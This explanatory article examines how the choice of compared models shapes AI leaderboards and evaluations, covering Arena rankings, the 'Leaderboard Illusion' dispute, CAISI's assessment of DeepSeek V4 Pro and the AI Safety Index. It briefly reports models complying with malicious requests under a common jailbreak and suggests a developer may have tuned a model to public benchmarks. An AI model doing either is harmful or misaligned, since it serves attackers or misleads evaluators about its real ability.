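A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. This lets the formula compare two models that were never matched directly, using their results against shared opponents. A third model can therefore change their order.

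Suppose voters compare three models in pairs, with 100 votes per pair. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 60 to 40. When every pair has the same number of votes, the formula ranks models by total wins, so B comes first with 125, followed by A with 95 and C with 80. Removing C and all the votes involving it puts A ahead of B, by 55 to 45.

No set of strengths could fit those votes well, because the formula assumes that A, B and C differ along a single line, but their results go in a circle. If real votes fitted the formula, removing C would make the comparison of A and B less precise but wouldn't shift it toward either model.

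Real votes don't perfectly fit the assumptions behind a ranking, so removing one model can change the order of the others. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models and removed the model they estimated to be most influential, along with its 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. However, their measure of agreement between the two rankings implies that only about 1.5% of pairs swapped order. This was also close to a worst case. In MT-Bench, a smaller set of votes from experts, removing the most influential model took out 30% of the votes but changed no ranks.

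### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A public dispute began in April 2025 over which models Arena chose to show. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Their first complaint was that Arena let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release.

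Choosing the best of many scores inflates the reported score, even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about two standard errors too high on average. The other 26 scores would be missing because they were lower, which is a pure case of informative missingness.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena also appears to have differed from the version that the public could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that the entry was a customized model, optimized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the public version.

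The other main complaint was about the removal of models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had stopped appearing without notice to their developers. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. A model removed early keeps a rating based on old opponents and questions, while the remaining models face new ones. The researchers argue that this violates the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry formula and makes the ratings of open models less reliable.

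"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena publish every score permanently, cap private versions at perhaps three per company at a time, and remove open and closed models at equal rates. It also recommends that Arena list every removed model and return to choosing which pairs of models to compare based on how uncertain their relative ranking is. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this, and the missing results are a problem regardless of who reports them.

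LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of head-to-head votes, so the boost is small, though it could still decide the order of two closely matched models.

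One disagreement was mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8%, and put the figure for open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues now estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company has tested more than ten versions at once, it will label scores provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. These changes would deal with most of the inflation and some of the secrecy about removals. They wouldn't reveal the unpublished scores, because LMArena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models. Willison made a similar criticism of LMArena's first reply on social media, arguing that the hidden scores would help people see how well each company is doing.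 The critics have the better case on disclosure, though LMArena is more convincing about the size of the boost.

### Rankings that resist dropped and duplicate entries

More recent work tries to measure how fragile rankings are or to make them more robust. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a very small share of votes changes the top of most of the vote-based leaderboards it examined. In the Arena data that Oyarhoseini and colleagues used, dropping five well-chosen votes out of 57,477 replaced the leader. On MT-Bench, it took 92 out of 3,355.

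A simple defense is to rank one model above another only when the votes support that order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which one model overtakes another only if their margins of error don't overlap. Changing the result then took about 13 times as many altered votes on average, although the results on several leaderboards still changed.

Duplicates need a different remedy. If most users like terse answers and a large minority like warm ones, a leaderboard that adds up all the votes could fill its top three places with near-copies of one terse model, none of which would suit the minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) draws on the theory of fair representation, which holds that the result should reflect the tastes of any large group that shares them. On that principle, a second copy adds little because the first already serves the people who want it. The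 method helps someone choosing a shortlist, but it doesn't show which of two models is safer.

Pairwise majority resists duplicates completely, but Gordienko and colleagues found a reason to still use mean win rate. They asked how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to train a model on to push it to the top.

| Ranking method | MMLU, 22 models and 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models and 24 tasks |
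|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The figures are for the typical model, and they assume that training on a test produces a perfect score. Win rates were the hardest to rig because a perfect score on a few tests moves a model up only a limited number of places, but can raise its average a lot. Mean win rate therefore protects against developers who train on the tests, but whoever chooses which models to compare can still change the order. Majority rule did reasonably well against both problems, and in both benchmarks one model beat every other, so there was no cycle for first place.

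### When the panel stops mattering

The problem disappears if every model takes the same fixed tests and each model's score depends only on its own answers. The AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies, also avoids the problem by grading against a fixed standard.

Adding or removing a model can still reorder the others if it changes the test or how answers are judged. Akinode and colleagues used plain refusal rates, yet dropping isiXhosa to keep Grok-3 in the comparison reversed the order of two other models. The choice of models also affects the test when an evaluator discards questions that every model passes, or weights questions by a difficulty estimated from the models' answers, as item response theory does. A judge who sees several models' answers side by side may rate a mediocre one more generously when the others are terrible.

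Even a clean absolute score is partly luck, and the number of models compared affects how much luck raises the top score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that the winner's score was more than one percentage point too high in seven. In 12 of the 14, the results couldn't separate the winner from at least one other model.

The top score's overstatement grows as more models are compared. If every model were equally safe and each score had a standard error of two points, the best of four would score about two points too high on average, and the best of 20 nearly four. Adding a model therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged but gives readers slightly more reason to doubt the top one. Adding questions to the test reduces the overstatement.

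## How untested comparisons are estimated, and how the reference model is chosen

When a model has no result on a test, evaluators can estimate how it compares with models that took the test by using other tests they share and models they have both been compared with. Statisticians call this an indirect comparison. The US testing body CAISI used this technique to evaluate the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the most capable American models. That figure depends on how CAISI handled missing results and which models it used as the reference.

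### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 in April and published the results on 1 May. Its nine tests measure capability rather than safety, although skill at cyberattacks is itself a safety concern. The same calculations would work on safety scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 32% |
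| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
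| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 was tested on only some of the cybersecurity challenges, and CAISI estimated its score on the full set. GPT-5.4 mini has no score for abstract reasoning because of technical problems during the run.

Most of V4's deficit comes from cybersecurity, PortBench and abstract reasoning, where it trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points. It trails by no more than seven points on any of the other six tests. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, but its overall score is 199 points lower.

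### Placing models that took different tests

The overall scores come from item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who had answered different questions. CAISI used the simplest version, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on only two numbers:

P(correct) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses, with a question in place of the rival model. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving each of the five subjects equal weight.

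CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75%, but Hong, reporting the results for Digital Today, misstated this as making a model three times more likely to solve a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

The example below has three invented models and two tests. For simplicity, it treats all questions in a test as equally hard.

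| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Not taken | 1000 |
| B | Not taken | 50% | 1000 |
| C | 50% | 25% | 800 |

Models A and B have no test in common, but model C took both Test 1 and Test 2. C's odds of success are 1 to 1 on Test 1 and 1 to 3 on Test 2. A threefold difference in odds equals about 200 points, so Test 2 must be about 200 points harder. A's odds on Test 1 are three times C's, and so are B's on Test 2. A and B are therefore both about 200 points above C, which makes them about equal to each other.

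That tie depends entirely on C. If C had scored 10% on Test 2, its odds would have been 1 to 9, and the test would have looked about 400 points harder than Test 1. B's estimated ability would have risen to 1200, well above A's, even though A and B had given the same answers as before. An evaluator who links the tests through a different model can therefore get a different order for A and B.

### What the method assumes about missing results

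The formula gives each model a single ability that has to account for its results in every subject. When this works, comparing two models doesn't depend on which questions they answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, cites this "test-free measurement" as one reason for the method's special status. The chapter also warns about multidimensionality, which here means that a model may have several abilities that don't rise and fall together.

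An earlier CAISI evaluation can show how far off an estimate might be. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025, it reported complete results for seven models on eight tests. If Kimi's result on Cybench, one of the two cybersecurity tests, were missing, an analyst could estimate it from Kimi's 50.5% on the other, CVE-Bench. The analyst would use another model's scores on both tests to judge how much harder Cybench is.

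| Model used to link the tests | CVE-Bench | Cybench | Estimate for Kimi on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 60% |

Kimi actually scored 40%. Opus 4 did much worse on Cybench than on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 did better, so Cybench looks much harder judged by Opus 4's scores than by GPT-5's. Averaging over all six other models gives an estimate of 48%. CAISI's full method uses individual questions and many more results, so it should usually be more accurate, but it has the same problem when models differ in their strengths.

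CAISI's estimate of V4's cybersecurity score is safer than these because it is based on V4's answers to part of the same test. The estimate is sound if the challenges V4 attempted were typical of the rest, but CAISI doesn't explain how it chose them.

Analysts also have to assume something about why results are missing. The usual assumption, stated in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), is that once a model's ability is known, the absence of a result reveals nothing more about what it would have been. Many gaps fit this assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that gaps in AI results often follow from how evaluators plan their tests, and that the pattern of gaps is informative because newer models tend to be more capable. If evaluators stop giving new models an old test, the new models' higher abilities explain the gap and the estimates stay sound.

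The assumption fails when whether a score is missing depends on what the score would have been (informative missingness). If a developer withholds a poor cybersecurity result, for example, the formula estimates the missing score from the model's better results in other subjects, and the overall score comes out too high. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its assumption doesn't rule out this bias.

Researchers can check part of the assumption. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps were unrelated to the models' size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models, which was reasonable for 4% of the data. But researchers can't check whether a gap is related to the missing score itself, because they don't have that score.

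GPT-5.4 mini's missing ARC-AGI-2 result looks harmless by this standard, since a technical fault probably has little to do with how well the model reasons. But ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in CAISI's table, so the model's overall score includes no direct evidence of that ability. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini differ by 51 points overall. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points, so the evaluation can't establish which model is better.

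In NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, CAISI and another NIST laboratory urged evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical models. For V4, CAISI published the formula and the weights but not its assumptions about missing results, and promised a fuller account later. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists how to compare or combine different evaluations among the field's open questions.

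### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI converted V4's score into a lag by finding the American model with similar ability. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's published results. According to those, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek itself claimed less than that in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which estimates that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quoted the estimate and added that the gap felt larger.

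*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the lag between Chinese and American models can be defined in several ways. A backward-looking lag is the time since American models reached the level Chinese models have now, while a forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. Few models have identical scores, so analysts have to match a model with those that have the closest scores or fit a trend line through each country's best models.

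The lag therefore depends on which models define each country's frontier. CAISI counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. According to Hong, V4 scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, the previous best Chinese model. If CAISI had not tested V4, the best Chinese score would have been about 600. American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. At that pace, 200 points take about three and a half months, so leaving out V4 would have lengthened the reported lag by that much, to almost a year.

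CAISI may have missed other Chinese models. In enraged_camel's Hacker News thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one reader objected that GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 seemed to be absent. tomwong001's personal notes, *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, list the Chinese models on what appears to be CAISI's chart, with none between Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's own report describes V4 as on a par with both GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 on public tests of AI agents, so either could plausibly have beaten V4 on CAISI's tests.

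| Model missing from the panel | Effect on the reported lag |
|---|---|
| A Chinese model stronger than V4 | The lag looks too long |
| An American model that reached V4's level before GPT-5 did | The lag looks too short |
| A new American model far stronger than V4 | None if the analyst matches V4 with its nearest neighbor, but a trend line could shift either way |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, is an example of the last row. scaling01 estimated the lag of Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July. Counting Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking figure, because Kimi K3 was far less capable. But counting Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's estimated rate of progress from 18 to 25 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by a similar method. On the trend lines, Chinese models would match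 Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

Release dates are also an imperfect measure of when a laboratory reached a given level. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies, the lag between release dates will understate the lag between laboratories.

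The method used to convert a score gap into a time lag can matter as much as the models compared. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on its index. It also estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right, because the four-month figure comes from comparing actual releases and the seven-month figure depends on assuming steady progress since 2024.

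| Source | Chinese model | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as interpreted by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

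News reports also give the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record. The next month, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A small percentage gap is compatible with a lag of many months, because on a test where every good model scores above 90%, a two-point difference could represent a year of progress.

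### The dispute over CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and contrasted it with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady one. CAISI's text says that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months and doesn't claim that the gap is widening. The personal notes on the chart describe the two countries' lines as having similar slopes.

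The Artificial Analysis index also favors some skills over others. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and it doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. The index may be a good guide to everyday usefulness, but it will make a country look closer to the frontier if its developers concentrate on coding agents.

Another reader in the Hacker News thread, ollin, offered two explanations for V4's poor results on some of the tests. One is that DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The other, less charitable explanation is that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

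Of the three tests on which V4 fell far behind, the less charitable reading fits only PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published. The abstract reasoning questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI describes its cybersecurity test as public. V4's deficit was about equally large on all three, so secrecy at CAISI can't be the main explanation.

CAISI also gave reasons to trust the comparison. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. It ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. It also checked its setup for faults by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

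These are good safeguards against rigged results, but they leave some room for doubt. GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions, so reproducing that score is weak evidence that V4 was working properly as an agent, and two of its three large deficits were on agent tests. V4 might do better with different agent software. One of CAISI's charts is also lopsided. It compares the benchmarks DeepSeek reported with only the CAISI tests on which V4 lags, and leaves out the mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. The evidence that V4 is weaker on unfamiliar tasks is fairly strong, but the eight-month figure could easily change with a different set of tests.

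### One American model for the cost comparison

To compare costs, CAISI needed a reference model to judge V4 against. It started with American models and removed any that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across all seven. CAISI excluded PortBench because its cost method can't yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini had no valid result. Hong reported the range as "41 to 53 percent better", which misstates the 41% higher cost as a saving.

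CAISI's filters are sensible, since a buyer wouldn't replace V4 with a much weaker model. But the price filter uses the cost of a token, not the cost of finishing a task, so it would have removed an American model that had expensive tokens but needed few enough of them to be cheaper overall. V4 also gets its best results on public benchmarks, so using those to judge performance made it harder for American models to qualify, and a cheap model that matched V4 overall might have been excluded. Both filters could therefore have made V4 look like better value than it is, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CAISI designed the comparison to make DeepSeek look bad.

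Which model costs less also depends on the job. V4 charges $1.74 per million new input tokens and GPT-5.4 mini charges $0.75, but V4 is much cheaper for input that the service has recently processed and stored ($0.0145 against $0.075). Per million output tokens, V4 charges $3.48 and GPT-5.4 mini charges $4.50. A job with a million new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens therefore costs $2.09 on V4 and $1.20 on GPT-5.4 mini. A job with five million stored input tokens and the same output costs $0.42 on V4 and $0.83 on GPT-5.4 mini.

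In September 2025 CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's costs. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one of four American reference models cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. NIST summarized this as DeepSeek models costing more than "comparable U.S. models", although the 35% figure was for only one American model. By May 2026 the DeepSeek model, the American reference model and the tests had all changed, so readers can't tell from the two reports how much DeepSeek's own efficiency had improved.

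Both reports compared DeepSeek only with American models. That comparison is relevant to national competition, but someone choosing a cheap open-weight model would also want to see V4 compared with Kimi or GLM.

### Reference models for safety

The choice of reference model can have a large effect on safety comparisons. In September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American reference models answered 8%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models.

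In its July safeguard tests, CAISI ran four closed American models (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus) with the companies' filters switched on. It ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without adding any filters. The comparison therefore combines the difference between Chinese and American models with the difference between open-weight and hosted ones. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially for safeguards.

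An American open-weight model would have helped separate the effect of open weights from that of country of origin. CAISI had included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 panel, and OpenAI's downloadable models did very badly in the NBC News tests. If gpt-oss had answered as many biology questions as GLM-5.2, the natural conclusion would have been that open-weight models need better safeguards, wherever they come from. CAISI's setup still suits someone choosing between a hosted American service and a private copy of GLM-5.2, because it matches what they would get.

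### A full assessment and a preliminary one

The July assessment found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall capability, and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber capability. The estimate of China's overall lag had fallen from eight months in May to six, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The May estimate used 16 benchmarks in five subjects, while the July one used 15 in four and left out abstract reasoning. V4 had done badly on that subject, so its omission may have shortened the estimated lag by itself.

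The May chart's caption also limited the chart to publicly released models. The July caption has no such limit, and the July results include Mythos Preview.

CAISI was right to be cautious in calling GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. On each of the seven tests outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and V4 score within 2.1 percentage points of each other, and V4 is ahead on two. Any clear advantage for GLM-5.2 must therefore come from cybersecurity, where there is the least data on V4.

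| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | 32% (estimated) |

The same table shows the risk of judging cyber capability from one test. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but behind it on the other test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are almost level on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the other test.

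Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed the model later that month, its weights had not been released, and the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore bases the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. The other models' scores come from more tasks and a wider range of skills.

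The institutes disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. Such a margin accounts for chance variation from using only 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the skills ExploitBench leaves out, so the uncertainty is larger than the chart shows.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above the 21.4% it scored in CAISI's own assessment. The two models ranked in the same order in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which didn't count towards the overall score. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The preliminary report is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 falls between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on these tasks, but weak evidence for a precise overall score or a lag in months.

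### Comparators in drug trials

Medicine has a longer history of disputes over which comparisons to make. In 2006, Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and about 90% of the sponsored trials favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore have opposite results, depending on who paid for them.

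The paper points to choices such as the dose of the rival drug, how quickly doctors raised it, which patients could take part and the wording of the findings. It doesn't accuse the companies of inventing data. A company can pick a rival its drug is likely to beat, or give a strong rival at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

Developers and governments that test AI make choices similar to those made in drug trials. Choosing a benchmark on which one's own model does well is like choosing a convenient rival drug, and choosing a model's settings is like choosing a dose. For its mathematics tests in July, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were less than two percentage points apart on each of those tests, so the wrong prompt could have created a gap several times larger than the real one.

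Network meta-analysis is medicine's method for combining trials that tested different pairs of drugs. In the simplest case, one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo. Subtracting one result from the other gives an indirect comparison of A and B:

effect of A over B = (effect of A over placebo) − (effect of B over placebo)

An indirect comparison combines the errors of both direct comparisons. If A beats the placebo by five points and B beats it by three, each with a standard error of one, A's estimated advantage over B is two points, with a standard error of 1.4. Researchers need about four times as many patients to make an indirect comparison as precise as a direct one.

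The answer is meaningful only if the trials form a connected network, in which a chain of comparisons links every drug to every other. The trials must also be similar in whatever affects how well the drugs work. If A's trial enrolled mildly ill patients and B's enrolled severely ill ones, the subtraction mixes the difference between the drugs with the difference between the patients. Direct and indirect evidence should agree where both exist, and statisticians treat a large disagreement as a warning that the trials weren't similar enough.

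CAISI meets the first requirement because its models share many tests. It also runs the tests itself, which helps with the second because it can keep budgets and software the same. That is much harder for anyone who collects scores from several companies' reports. CAISI could check the third by hiding results it already has and testing how well the formula recovers them, as in the Cybench example, but neither the May nor the July report describes such a check.

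AI evaluators can also do what doctors often can't and run the missing test, since testing a downloaded model requires computing time but no patients. Yet the July table still listed the 32% estimate for V4's cybersecurity score more than two months after CAISI first published it.

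## How coverage gaps enter governance judgements

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the summer 2026 grades, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) converts the experts' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them.

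The Index aims to cover companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. To select them, the institute looked at Arena's leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and at each company's continued investment. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The institute applies the rule with some discretion. DeepSeek had no top-ten model on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released V4 after the cut-off, and the experts graded the company partly on V4's results. Keeping DeepSeek turned out to be a good decision, because going strictly by the April leaderboard would have excluded a company that was about to release one of the strongest Chinese models.

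Moonshot AI got no such exception, even though its Kimi K2.5 was the best Chinese model on CAISI's scale before V4. The Index also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these omissions follow from the rule, which is based on capability rather than use, so a popular product such as Microsoft's Copilot doesn't qualify its maker for inclusion. Moonshot's absence is harder to explain, although Arena's voters may have ranked its models lower than CAISI's tests did.

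| Company | Overall score | Returned the survey | Missing benchmark results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | One score of zero left out of an average |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | All four sets of benchmarks |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | One test of six in one set |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | None |
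| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | None |

### Best and worst of nine

The experts graded against written standards, so adding Mistral in this edition did not directly affect other companies' scores. Mistral, which is French and the only European company included, came last. DeepSeek, which the institute kept as an exception, would have been last without Mistral, and xAI would have been last if both had been left out. Which company came last therefore depended on two decisions about whom to include.

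Ranks counted from the top are more reliable in this case. The Index reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and adding Mistral can't have caused that because Mistral finished below xAI. But a newcomer that scored higher than xAI would have pushed it down further, even if xAI's conduct hadn't changed. Similarly, Anthropic ranked first among only the nine companies included.

Under the heading "European dissonance", the Index contrasts Europe's leadership in regulation with the last-place ranking of its top AI company, Mistral. This is a fair comment on Mistral, but it isn't evidence about European developers in general, because the Index graded only one.

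The grading sheets show all nine companies side by side, so comparisons can still influence the grades. For example, reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger than expected", which compares it with an unstated baseline. This effect is probably small next to the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but it could matter for Z.ai and Alibaba, whose scores differ by 0.01.

### Companies that didn't answer

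The institute sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that firms rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return it. These four also have the lowest scores, averaging 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five companies that answered.

Some of that difference is probably real, since a company that takes safety seriously is more likely to have something to report. But not answering the survey directly lowers a company's grade, because participation is one of the 37 indicators. It also leaves reviewers with less evidence on many of the others. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it's difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

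Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the sheet on such testing has only "No public mention". All four companies got an F for risk assessment, so Z.ai's disclosure neither helped nor hurt its grade relative to the other three. Grading all four is better than the inclusion rule in *EvalSafetyGap*, which dropped companies that disclosed too little and so spared them a bad result.

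Treating silence as failure can blame a company unfairly, since it may have good safeguards that it doesn't describe. But the institute can't give credit for work it has no evidence of, and giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward them for not disclosing. The scores make sense as grades for demonstrated safety but are less reliable as estimates of how safe each company is.

### Gaps in the benchmark results

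The Current Harms section of the Index uses four sets of safety benchmarks: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and a collection from the Center for AI Safety. Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, has no score on any of them. The sheets mark its scores "Not available" without giving a reason. Benchmark teams usually test models through a public API, and the Canadian audit found that Meta AI had none, which may explain the missing scores.

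Meta's D− for current harms therefore depends on the other five indicators in that section, including privacy and safety incidents. Benchmark results could have raised or lowered that grade, but not changed Meta's fourth place overall. Even an A+ would have raised its overall score only to about 1.9, below Google DeepMind's 2.01, and an F would have lowered it to about 1.2, still above Z.ai.

Alibaba's gap is smaller, but it does change a ranking. In the Center for AI Safety's collection, each model's average should cover six tests, and lower scores are better. Alibaba's Qwen has no result for one of them, Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well an AI agent resists misuse and malicious instructions. Most models did badly on that test, so leaving it out improved Qwen's average.

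| Model | Average in the Index | Average on the five tests all of them took |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 54.1 |

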